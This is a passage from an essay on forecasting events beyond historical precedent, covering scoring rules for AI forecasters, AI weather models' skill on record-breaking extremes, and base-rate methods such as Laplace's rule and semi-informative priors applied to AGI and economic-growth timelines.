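The models in these experiments worked only from the prompt, so a system with access to news might learn of a lockdown or a currency reform in time. But if the problem remained, most current tests would not reveal it. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions. Merrill and colleagues recommend that tests also use a score that covers the whole range of outcomes, such as the CRPS, or compute Brier scores at several high thresholds.

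The second option works only if the thresholds are high enough. Merrill and colleagues tried nine thresholds on the measles data, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the actual outcomes, and stronger models did better at every one. The failure appears only at levels that cases almost never reached. In the earlier example, the model with a 90th percentile of 5,000 might give a 17% chance of more than 3,000 cases. If the outcome is 100, that forecast's Brier score is only 0.03. The CRPS adds up these small penalties over thousands of possible case counts, so the total becomes large.

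The CRPS also has a drawback, because its result depends on the scale used. If a test scores the logarithm of the number of cases, 90th percentiles of 500 and 5,000 receive penalties of about 0.07 and 0.17 when the outcome is 100. The higher estimate's penalty is then about 2.4 times as large, instead of 12 times. Merrill and colleagues argue that sensitivity to huge overshoots is the purpose of the score. That is sensible for a hospital, where each extra bed costs money. For someone who wants to know whether AI will double an economy's output or multiply it many times over, ratios may matter more, so the logarithmic version may be the better test.

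The Forecasting Research Institute plans to add percentile questions to ForecastBench. These could show whether stronger models are too confident that rapid growth will continue or just allow for the possibility, but only if the questions include cases where growth continues as well as cases where it stops.

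## Forecasting beyond the training record: the evidence from weather models

Weather is the best available test of whether an AI forecaster can predict events more extreme than any in its training data. Researchers can check forecasts within days, and local records are broken somewhere almost every day. Physics-based models offer a useful comparison because they calculate the weather from equations that hold in both ordinary and record conditions. Researchers can also remove one kind of storm from the training data, retrain a model and test whether it can still predict storms of that kind.

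An AI weather model is a neural network that learns how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, typically six hours later. It forecasts further ahead by feeding its own output back in. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of global weather that combines past observations with a physics-based model. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that AI models now match or beat physics-based ones on most average scores. The evidence on record-breaking weather conflicts, largely because research groups have tested different kinds of model and scored them in different ways.

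### Removing the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that takes relatively little computing power to train. They removed from its 1979–2015 training data every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, along with a quarter of the data. For comparison, they made a data set of the same size by removing other moments at random. They trained five copies of the model on each version and tested them on the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018–2023.

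The copies trained on strong storms forecast the new ones fairly well, though generally a little too weak, while the copies trained without strong storms failed. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. Almost all forecasts from the copies trained on strong storms brought the pressure below 970 hectopascals, the level of a Category 5 storm. Every forecast from the other copies began with Lee weakening, and the pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals for all five days.

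Starting the forecasts later, when the storms were already strong, did not help, because the predicted pressure then moved back towards the range in the training data. Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem, since copies of the model trained without strong storms did as well as the others on global weather, storm tracks and weaker cyclones.

Sun and colleagues also trained copies of the model with strong storms removed from only one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These copies did much better. They forecast that every tested storm in that basin would intensify, and in many cases their forecasts reached Category 5 pressures. In the Western Pacific, they matched the fully trained model on 3 of 13 storms. The remaining gap may be due only to the smaller number of strong storms in their training data.

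The model could evidently apply what it learned in one ocean to another, but only between storms that work the same way. With all strong tropical cyclones removed, the training data still contained many winter storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, yet these did not help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from heat that rising moist air releases, while winter storms draw theirs from the contrast between warm and cold air masses, so low pressure goes with a different pattern of winds in each.

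This is the cleanest experiment on the question, because only the training data changed. But it covers only one older model and one kind of storm. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to fail in the same way because they learn similarly, but retraining those models would cost far more. Messori and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier, much smaller experiment by Scher and Messori. A neural network could reproduce a simple chaotic system almost perfectly, but did very poorly on any part of the system's behaviour left out of its training.

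### New records in 2018 and 2020

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) left the models unchanged and looked for occasions when the weather went beyond the record. The study divided the world's land into about 244,000 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, it found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. In 2020, the weather broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. One heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells, so the number of separate events is far smaller.

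One study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over the whole test year, the AI models were generally more accurate. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every lead time (how far ahead a forecast looks). The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme the records were. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather exceeded the old record.

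Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a soft upper limit near the most extreme value in their training data. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang says they behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling". The three AI models also tended to miss the same records, probably because they were trained on the same data. Agreement among them that no record was coming would therefore have been poor evidence.

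### Why squared error mutes extremes

All three AI models give a single value for each place and time, and developers typically train such models to minimise the squared error, (forecast − outcome)², or a similar measure. Suppose the temperature tomorrow has an equal chance of being 36, 39 or 42°C, and the local record is 40°C. For a forecast x of an uncertain outcome Y, the expected squared error is

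E[(x − Y)²] = (x − mean of Y)² + variance of Y

As with the Brier score, only the first term depends on the forecast, so the best forecast is the mean, 39°C. Its expected squared error is 6, compared with 15 for a forecast of 42°C. A model trained this way learns to forecast 39°C, which is below the record, even though there is a one-in-three chance of breaking it. If the model made the best forecast by this measure on thousands of such days, it would never predict a record.

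Averaging also blurs the forecast map. If a storm may pass either north or south of a city, the average of the two possibilities is a broad area of moderate wind, which would occur in neither case. At longer lead times, the model averages more possibilities and the forecast becomes smoother.

HRES calculates one possible course of the weather, so it would forecast 42°C on some of these days and 36°C on others. An ensemble produces many possible courses from slightly different starting conditions. If a third of its members reach 42°C, the chance of a record is about one in three. Newer AI models also produce ensembles. Some are trained to generate varied but realistic weather, and others are trained on the CRPS, a score that measures the accuracy of the whole range of predicted outcomes. Their forecasts can average 39°C and still include a chance of 42°C.

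### The forecaster's dilemma

Testing forecasts only on events that turned out to be extreme creates another problem. Suppose the temperature reaches 42°C on one day in three, and the ideal average forecast is 39°C. On the 42°C days, that forecast is always 3 degrees too low, while a forecaster that predicts 42°C every day looks perfect, despite being wrong on the other two days out of three. If people judge forecasts only after disasters, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy, a problem that Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named in *Forecaster's Dilemma*.

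They demonstrate it with a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of μ, which the forecaster can know in advance, and random noise. The outcomes have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and noise makes up two thirds of their variance. An ideal forecaster states μ, while an "extremist" always states μ + 2.5.

| Cases that count | Ideal forecaster's mean squared error | Extremist's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
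| All | 0.67 | 6.96 |
| Outcomes above 1.64 (the top 5%) | 2.12 | 1.61 |

The ideal forecaster's apparent bias grows with the size of the event. When the outcome is y, its forecast averages y/3, because on average two thirds of an extreme outcome is luck. The forecast is therefore an average of 1.33 too low when the outcome is 2, and 2 too low when the outcome is 3. Zhang and colleagues attributed the same straight-line pattern to a ceiling, but the ideal forecaster has no ceiling.

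The effect is smaller when the outcome is more predictable. If noise made up only 5% of the variance, the ideal forecast would be 0.15 too low for an outcome of 3. Temperature is fairly predictable two days ahead, so selection should bias a two-day temperature forecast much less than a ten-day one.

Selection alone also can't explain why HRES did better than the AI models. Suppose a physics-based model picks one of the three possible temperatures at random. On the days that reach 42°C, its forecasts still average 39°C, the same 3 degrees too low. Their mean squared error is 15, against 9 for the model that always predicts 39°C. An ideal single simulation should therefore have larger squared errors than an ideal average, even on record days. HRES must have had some other advantage. It may predict extremes too often, which would improve its score in a test on records alone, or the choice of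 reference data may have favoured it. The AI models may also have extrapolated poorly.

Zhang and colleagues knew of the dilemma, so they ran a second test on cases where both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. This avoids the problem because it selects cases by their forecasts instead of their outcomes. HRES still performed better. But when another group later ran a similar test for heat, which model performed better depended on which reconstruction of the weather they treated as the truth.

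### AI ensembles on record heat, cold and wind

In October 2026, two groups tested AI ensembles against the European Centre's ensemble, the IFS. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) examines forecasts of heat over land in 2022, made up to five days ahead. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than all 50 forecasts in the IFS ensemble. For WeatherNext 2, an AI ensemble from Google DeepMind, the share was 9–17%. In London, during the July 2022 heatwave, the observed temperature was above all the IFS forecasts even 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles assigned a substantial probability to temperatures near it.

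These percentages count only days on which a record was broken, so they too can favor a forecaster that predicts too many records. For example, Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to the IFS, which cut its share of completely missed records to 9–16%, about as good as WeatherNext 2. But the corrected ensemble predicted about 1.4 times as many records as occurred, while WeatherNext 2 predicted almost exactly the right number.

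A fair comparison also has to count the days without a record, as the Brier score does. For forecasts of whether a record would fall three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the IFS's, and the corrected IFS's was 14% better than the IFS's. The AI advantage was smaller, but still present, when forecasts were compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations. About half of all records at the stations were still hotter than every WeatherNext 2 ensemble member, compared with 62–63% for the IFS. Some of these misses may occur because a station measures one spot, while the forecast covers a grid cell many kilometres wide.

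*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with the IFS, also for 2022, and added cold and wind. Its main score covers every day but counts only the part of the CRPS beyond the old record, so it penalizes both missed records and false alarms. The table shows the AI ensembles' scores relative to the IFS at the old record.

| Type of record | Two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
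|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18% to 34% better | 2% to 10% better |
| Cold | 34% to 41% better | 9% to 17% better |
| Wind | three ensembles 16% to 19% better, one 29% worse | the same three better, the other worse |

A stricter test raised the threshold to two standard deviations beyond the old record, where the standard deviation measures how much the monthly extreme varies from year to year. For wind forecasts ten days ahead, two of the three leading AI ensembles fell about 5% behind the IFS at this level. Only the third, ArchesWeatherGen, stayed ahead throughout.

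For heat two days ahead, the AI advantage over the IFS grew to 55–62% at the higher threshold, but this is weak evidence of skill in forecasting actual extreme heat. Only 28 cases went that far beyond the record. The IFS gave such events about eight times as much probability as their frequency justified, so the AI ensembles gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms. In those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than that of the IFS.

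The evidence of skill beyond the record is stronger for cold. In the 203 cases at the higher threshold, WeatherNext 2's error beyond the threshold was about half that of the IFS. Many of these cases probably come from the same few cold spells, but the improvement came from the extreme events themselves.

The two October papers seem to disagree about the IFS. Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted far too many of the most extreme ones. Wessel and colleagues mainly checked forecasts against the HRES analysis, the data from which HRES starts its forecasts, while Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5. The papers also used different grids and thresholds. The IFS may look worse against ERA5 partly because its typical temperatures differ slightly from ERA5's, and Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge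 that this may explain some of the growing AI advantage for heat.

### How scores and reference data change the ranking

No data set gives the true temperature everywhere, and reconstructions disagree most about extremes. By Wessel and colleagues' definition, ERA5 contained about 623,000 heat records in 2022 and the HRES analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 were in both.

Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the 2020 forecasts of GraphCast and HRES to see how much this matters. They kept the set of ERA5 records fixed and changed only the data they measured the errors against. The table gives the root mean squared errors of forecasts two days ahead.

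| Records | Reference data | HRES | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | ERA5 | 2.27°C | 1.42°C |
| Heat | HRES analysis | 0.87°C | 1.40°C |
| Wind | ERA5 | 1.35 m/s | 1.59 m/s |
| Wind | HRES analysis | 1.16 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

For heat, whichever model started from the data used to score the forecasts performs better. For wind, HRES performs better whichever data is used, so its advantage there is more credible. That advantage may still have little to do with records, because Messori and colleagues describe several studies in which AI models underestimated peak winds in storms, including storms that broke no record.

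The choice of score matters just as much. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored the same 2022 forecasts in several ways. Zhang also led the study that favoured HRES. The table shows how single-value models predicted heat records, with lead times from one to ten days combined.

| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Forecast records per actual record |
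|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES generally did better than the AI models when only observed records counted, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, because that score ignores false alarms. The AI models did better at longer lead times on a score that covers all days but gives weight only to values beyond the record. This second score is also biased, towards models that rarely predict records. If the record is 40°C, a forecast of 39°C gets a penalty of 1 when the temperature reaches 41°C, while a forecast of 41°C gets a penalty of 3 when it reaches only 39°C.

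HRES tends to predict too many heat records, which explains part of its success in the first test. This bias does not explain its lead on cold and wind records, because HRES predicted about the right number of those, while the AI models predicted far too few.

Biegert and colleagues also separated the forecasts' information content from their calibration. Forecasts from HRES and the better AI models contained roughly the same information about records, and their scores differed mostly because of calibration. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) had found a result more favourable to AI. After the same statistical correction was applied to every model, GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, including at record thresholds. That correction uses outcomes from the test period, so the results show what a user could have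 learned if the forecasts had been perfectly adjusted, which nobody could have done at the time.

Users may reasonably prefer different models depending on what protection costs them. Messori and colleagues cite a study of costs and losses that found HRES more valuable where protection is cheap compared with the damage, because it catches more extremes. An AI model from the same centre was more valuable where protection is expensive, because it raises fewer false alarms.

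Their November 2026 review still concludes that physics-based models are better than AI models at forecasting record-breaking weather. But it excluded preprints, including the October results, and almost all the studies of records it covers tested models trained on squared error. For heat and cold, the October results are better evidence about current AI ensembles, although both papers cover only one year.

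### New in one place and new everywhere

A record for one place may be ordinary weather somewhere else. In April 2024, Dubai received about twice the region's highest rainfall in the training data. Messori and colleagues report that GraphCast and another AI model forecast it up to eight days ahead. The models had learned from similar rainstorms in other parts of the world. Researchers call this transfer between regions "translocation".

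AI models can often forecast temperatures above local records because their training data include similar temperatures from other places. A 40°C day was new for London, but the training data contained many such days in other cities. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' count, GraphCast's two-day forecasts for 2020 exceeded previous local heat records 3,888 times. That was about half the number of heat records in ERA5, so the model predicted too few, but its forecasts were not limited to past local highs.

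Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data for every basin, which left the model no comparable examples. When they removed them from only one basin, the model could still learn from the other, and it recovered much of its skill. The studies of local records mostly test this easier kind of extrapolation. They are evidence against a general claim that AI models can't predict beyond local experience, but they don't overturn the result for globally unseen storms. None of the October papers repeated the removal experiment with an AI ensemble, so it is still unclear whether training on the full distribution would help with a storm that is new everywhere.

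A real event can also be familiar in some respects and new in others. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the US High Plains and temperatures fell by as much as 13.8°C in ten seconds. Messori and colleagues report that AI models predicted the front's timing and position three to four days ahead better than operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the AI models did not predict the extreme drop in temperature. One suggested reason is that they had learned how fast such fronts usually move, which helped them predict this front's movement, but its abruptness was unusual.

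### What carries over to social forecasting

The lessons about testing carry over almost completely to social questions, where the forecaster's dilemma is likely to be worse. The dilemma grows with the unpredictable share of an outcome, which is much larger for economic growth five years ahead than for temperature two days ahead. Lerch and colleagues note that after the 2008 financial crisis, the media credited the few economists who had predicted it with superior skill, without checking how often they had predicted crises that never came. Testing AI forecasts on questions chosen because the answers surprised people would repeat this mistake.

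Selecting cases by forecast avoids the bias of examining only the breaks with the past that occurred. A researcher can collect every occasion when a system gave a break a 10% chance and check whether one followed about 10% of the time. A system can pass this calibration test even though it called each individual break unlikely.

The difference between predicting an average and predicting a full distribution also matters for social and economic forecasts. Suppose an economy has an 80% chance of growing by 2% a year and a 20% chance of growing by 12% because of AI. The average is 4%, which matches neither outcome. A system trained to give the best single number could report 4% and be right on average, but a government that planned for 4% would be badly prepared for either outcome. Most AI forecasters for social questions already give probabilities or ranges, so this fault affects them less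 than it affected GraphCast.

The failure on unseen storms is harder to apply to transformative AI. A Category 5 storm follows the same physical laws as a Category 1 storm, so the removal experiment tests an unprecedented event without a regime change. Transformative AI could change the process being forecast, for example if firms began to respond differently to wages or interest rates. Such a change should be harder to forecast than a stronger version of a familiar storm, so success on record weather would be weak evidence that a model could forecast it.

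Social forecasting also has no equivalent of HRES. Economists have models based on theory, but they estimate many of the important numbers from past behaviour, and a regime change can alter those numbers. Some limits hold under any regime. An epidemic can't infect more people than exist, and data centres can't use more electricity than power stations supply. Such limits can rule out absurd forecasts, but they leave a very wide range of possible futures.

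Zhang and colleagues suggest training AI weather models on simulated extremes from physics-based climate models, which can produce plausible heatwaves hotter than any on record. Developers could train a forecaster on simulated economies in the same way, but nobody has a simulator they could trust to show how advanced AI would affect a real economy.

Language models have one advantage over weather models in that they can learn from descriptions as well as measurements. FourCastNet was not trained on textbooks about cyclones, but a language model's training text includes theories, histories and arguments about events that have never happened. That text may also include cases from other countries and centuries that resemble part of what AI could do, such as the mechanisation of farming. AI-driven change in a single occupation or country might then be like the rain in Dubai, which was new locally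 but had precedents elsewhere.

The winter storms show how such comparisons can fail. They had the same low pressure as the missing cyclones, but a different mechanism produced it, and they did not help the model forecast those cyclones. Transformative AI may bring fast growth, as the industrial revolution did, but it could also do research and design better AI, whereas steam engines could not improve themselves. If that difference determines how fast change happens, even a detailed knowledge of industrialisation might not give a forecaster a useful example of what comes next.

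## Assigning probabilities to events that have never happened

A forecaster without a comparable past case still has to state a probability. A river that has never overtopped its town's wall might overtop it in the future, so an observed frequency of zero doesn't justify a forecast of zero. That forecast also could never be corrected, because forecasters update on new evidence by multiplying the odds, and zero times anything is zero. The starting probability therefore has to be above zero, but the observed frequency can't determine how far above.

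### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the event has the same unknown chance on every trial and that, before the first trial, every chance between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. If the event has happened s times in n trials, the probability that it happens next time is then

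(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains the rule with billiard balls. Someone rolls a ball across a table and marks where it stops, and the mark's position represents the unknown chance of success. They then roll n more balls and count each one that stops to the left of the mark as a success. The n + 1 balls on the table leave n + 2 gaps where the next ball could stop, including the two ends, and each gap is equally likely. After s successes, s + 1 of the gaps are to the left of the mark, so the chance that the next ball is a success is (s + 1)/(n + 2). After two successes in five rolls, that chance is 3/7.

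For an event that has not happened in n years, the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) for next year. To look further ahead, a forecaster multiplies the chances that each year passes without the event, and most of the terms cancel:

chance of no event in the next t years = (n + 1) / (n + t + 1)

After 70 years without the event, the chance of another ten years without it is 71/81, so the chance that it happens within ten years is about 12%. Counting in months instead gives 1 − 841/961, or 12.5%.

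The choice of time unit matters more when the record is short. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 48%. They disagree because, before seeing any data, the first gave an earthquake a 50% chance in a decade and the second gave it 91%.

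Sevilla and Erdil remove this dependence by dividing time into ever smaller units. If an event has not happened during a period T, the chance that it happens in the next period t becomes t/(T + t). This formula gives 50% for the earthquake and 12.5% for the event with a 70-year record. They warn that the result is still too high when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

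These choices matter less when more events are on record. With three past earthquakes as data, Laplace's original rule gave a 76% probability of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or above in Chile before 2030, and the modified version gave 62%. With fourteen, the figures were 60% and 56%.

### The choice of starting point

The 70-year example is about artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI research is usually dated from a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College. If no AGI exists at the end of 2026, after 70 years of research, the rule gives it a 12% chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

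But someone could reasonably start counting in 2012, when a neural network won an image recognition contest and set off the current boom in deep learning. That leaves only 14 years without AGI, and the chance for the next ten years rises to 1 − 15/25, or 40%. Someone else could argue that people have tried to automate their work since the first cities and start in 5000 BC, which gives about 0.1%. The starting date is the only information about AI used in any of these figures.

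The assumption that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible matters just as much. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* describes an alternative that reserves some probability for a pattern having no exceptions. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% belief that the event can never happen and otherwise follows Laplace. Seventy years without the event are certain if it is impossible, but have only a 1 in 71 chance under Laplace's assumptions. After 70 such years, the odds are therefore 71 to 1 that the event is impossible, and its chance of happening within the next ten years is 0.17%, compared with 12% under Laplace's assumptions alone.

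That answer is no more trustworthy. It is so low because Laplace's rule implies that most possible events happen almost immediately, so a long wait counts as strong evidence that the event is impossible. If the forecaster had expected a wait of centuries, 70 years without the event would be only weak evidence of that.

### The reference class problem

Choosing a starting date is one case of a wider difficulty. Forecasters can classify the same event in several ways, and the probability they assign it can depend on the classification. The arrival of AGI, for example, would be the success of an ambitious research programme, the solution of a hard scientific problem and perhaps the start of an economic revolution. Each description points to a different set of past cases with a different base rate.

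People usually treat the reference class problem as a problem for frequentists, who define probability as a frequency in some set of cases. The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the other main interpretations of probability also face it, including the view that a probability is a personal degree of belief. A language model's forecast therefore also faces the problem, even if the model never explicitly calculated a frequency, because someone can still ask which past cases should have informed the number.

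A forecaster that makes many predictions at once can reduce the reference class problem. If two ways of classifying borrowers give different default rates for thousands of loans, a lender can use the repayments to check which classification works better. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem in such settings but can't solve it for an individual case. AI forecasters answer thousands of questions, so they could learn which reference classes work for elections or share prices, but the arrival of transformative AI is an individual case.

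### Semi-informative priors

Davidson tried to improve on Laplace's rule without judging how close AI research was to its goal. Laplace's rule implies a 50% chance that researchers would build AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Nobody should have believed that in 1956, because ambitious projects rarely succeed so quickly. Davidson therefore replaced the rule's fixed assumptions with four inputs:

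- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first attempt.
- The number of virtual successes sets how strongly the forecaster holds to that initial estimate when attempts fail.
- The start time determines when to begin counting failures.
- The trial definition determines what counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year of research.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the number of virtual successes is v and n trials have failed, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

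1 / (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2 and v = 1. Davidson prefers a v between 0.5 and 1. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and v = 1, 100 years without the event lower the yearly probability to 1/200. With v = 10, it would fall only to 1/110, which Davidson considers too small a change.

The first-trial probability has the largest effect, and Davidson estimated it from several reference classes.

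| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a research field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) or 1/50 (optimistic) |
| Technologies that transform work and society | below 1/130 |
| High-impact technologies under development in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 |

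Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak. The first relies on a list of 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, that leaves out fields that failed. The mathematical data is the best of the four, but its connection to AGI is the most doubtful. Its base rate has also changed since then, because AI has now solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Alexander notes that in summer 2026 leading forecasters gave this only a 5% chance within the year.

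Davidson chose a first-trial probability of 1/300, with a plausible range from 1/1000 to 1/100. With v = 1, the chance of success within the next t years is t/(N + n + t − 1), where N is the inverse of the first-trial probability and n is the number of failed years so far. Davidson counted 64 failed years by the end of 2020, which gives a chance of AGI in the following 16 years of 16/379, or 4.2%. Laplace's rule gives 20% for the same period.

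Davidson then repeated the calculation with other kinds of trial, each defined as a percentage increase in total research work or in the computing power used to build the largest AI systems. Both quantities were growing quickly, so the period to 2036 would contain many more trials than years.

| Definition of a trial | Low estimate for AGI by 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
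| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Research work | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Finally, Davidson combined the results, giving 30% of the initial weight to each definition and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. The central estimate was 8%, and other plausible inputs gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

The method solves the problem of the starting date. From the end of 2026, the calendar-year version gives a 2.6% chance of AGI within ten years when counting from 1956 and 3.1% when counting from 2012, compared with 12% and 40% under Laplace's rule. But the result now depends heavily on the first-trial probability, and the reference class problem remains in the choice of that number. In Davidson's calculation of the chance of AGI by 2036, a first-trial probability of 1/50 gives 12% and one of 1/3000 gives 0.5%.

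A more serious limitation is that the method ignores what AI systems can do. At the end of 2020, the calendar-year version gave a 2.7% chance of AGI within the next ten years. Six years later it gives 2.6%, because the only new evidence it uses is six more years without AGI. Counting trials by computing power would reflect some of the progress, but only through the amount of hardware. Davidson acknowledged the omission. He expected it to make near-term estimates too high because the AI systems of 2021 were far from AGI, but it now probably makes them too low.

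A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* makes a more basic objection, that AI research has no clear first trial whose probability could tell us anything about later ones. Davidson replies to this kind of criticism that the trials need not be real, as long as the method spreads probability over the years in a reasonable way. Davidson also argues that other reasonable ways of spreading it would change the estimate for 2036 by less than a factor of two. This answers the worry about the mathematics but not the one about the inputs. A reader who sees only a figure of 8% can't tell whether it comes from thousands of cases or a few loose analogies, and so can't tell how easily new evidence should move it.

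### Past changes in economic growth

Another approach looks at the effects of transformative AI instead of the difficulty of building it. World economic growth has sped up greatly before, so forecasters can use those accelerations as the reference class. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson fitted a model to estimates of world output since two million BC. In Hanson's preferred version, output grew in three modes, with doubling times of 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. The last figure is an estimate of where growth is heading, as output was actually doubling about every 15 years.

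Growth was thus about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. If the next mode brought a similar acceleration, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The precision is misleading because it comes from so few cases. If the two past accelerations and the next one are independent draws from the same distribution, the next is equally likely to be the smallest, middle or largest of the three. It therefore has a two-thirds chance of falling outside the range of the first two. Hanson adds a third case by comparing hunting with the earlier growth of animal brains, but brain size is not a measure of economic output.

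The timing is even less certain. If industry lasted as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting doublings gives 2067 or 2075. Hanson also tested the models on data that ended in 1900. The preferred model predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, and an alternative that added four growth curves together predicted 35-fold. The actual increase was 37-fold. Both models fit the long history about equally well, so a forecaster in 1900 could not have chosen between them on fit alone.

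Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, avoids dividing history into separate modes. In Roodman's model, growth depends on the size of the economy, apart from random shocks and depreciation:

growth rate = s × (output)ᴮ

Using data back to 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B, the exponent relating the growth rate to output, at 0.55. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by about 46%, and the next doubling takes 68% as long. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. On this simplified rule, the next doubling would take 13 years and the one after that 9, and an infinite number of doublings would take about 41 years in total. In Roodman's full model, the median date of infinite output is 2047, and the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 10⁻⁶⁹.

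Infinite output is physically impossible, so the model must fail at some point. A similar calculation from 1960 predicted an infinite human population on November 13, 2026, a date that has now passed. Roodman therefore treats the projection only as a sign of direction. He suggests that output may increase greatly, probably because of AI, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. The probability of 10⁻⁶⁹ also assumes that the model is right. Even a 10% chance that it is wrong would matter far more than that figure.

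The same history supports the opposite forecast if it starts later. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, and population growth is slowing, so a forecaster who uses the last two centuries would expect world growth to settle at 2.5% or less. One who uses the last 12,000 years would expect growth to accelerate. Roodman points out that economic theory explains acceleration more easily, because a larger economy produces more ideas that everyone can use. This argument about causes is a reason to take the longer record seriously, but it does not provide a base rate.

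### Splitting an event into steps

When an event as a whole has no precedent, some of its parts may have one. A forecaster can list the steps that have to happen and estimate the chance of each one given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a doubling of economic growth through AI requires five steps: AI has to match human researchers, companies have to obtain enough chips and electricity, governments have to permit wide use, firms have to reorganise around it, and the gains have to exceed the losses in displaced industries. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the overall chance is

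0.8⁵ = 33%

If the forecaster instead gives every step a probability of 70%, the result is 17%. At 90%, it is 59%. An error of ten percentage points at every step roughly halves or doubles the forecast. Errors in different directions would partly cancel out, but a forecaster who is generally too sceptical will set the probability too low at every step.

Forecasters can also easily forget that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. The chance that companies obtain enough electricity might be 50% in general but 80% if AI already matches human researchers, because companies would then pay far more for it. Using 50% for that step would lower the overall forecast from 33% to 20%. A list of steps may also cover only one route to the outcome. If faster growth could happen another way, such as through AI that automates factories without doing any research, the forecaster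 has to add the probability of that route. Longer lists tend to lower forecasts, since even ten steps at 90% each give only 35% overall, so a detailed breakdown that looks careful can be badly wrong.

Davidson tested a version of this approach in which researchers must complete several steps before AGI arrives. This requirement greatly reduced the chance of success in the first decades but changed the estimate for 2036 by less than a factor of two. The model did not specify how many steps remained, so by 2020 only one might have been left.

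AI systems can produce such breakdowns with little effort. *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks* (2026) describes WorldFork, a system that expands a question into branching timelines and assigns a probability to each branch. On 24 past events, branching improved its Brier score from 0.282 to 0.214. This is weak support for the method because the sample is small and the original score was worse than the 0.25 that comes from always forecasting 50%.

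### Base rates against causes

Forecasters disagree about how much to rely on base rates for new events. Those who favour base rates can point to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found, as Roodman recounts, that people predict better when they add an "outside view" based on similar cases to an "inside view" based on the details. Project managers and political forecasters have since adopted the idea. The details of a plan tend to make success look likely, while the record of similar plans includes delays and failures that nobody expected.

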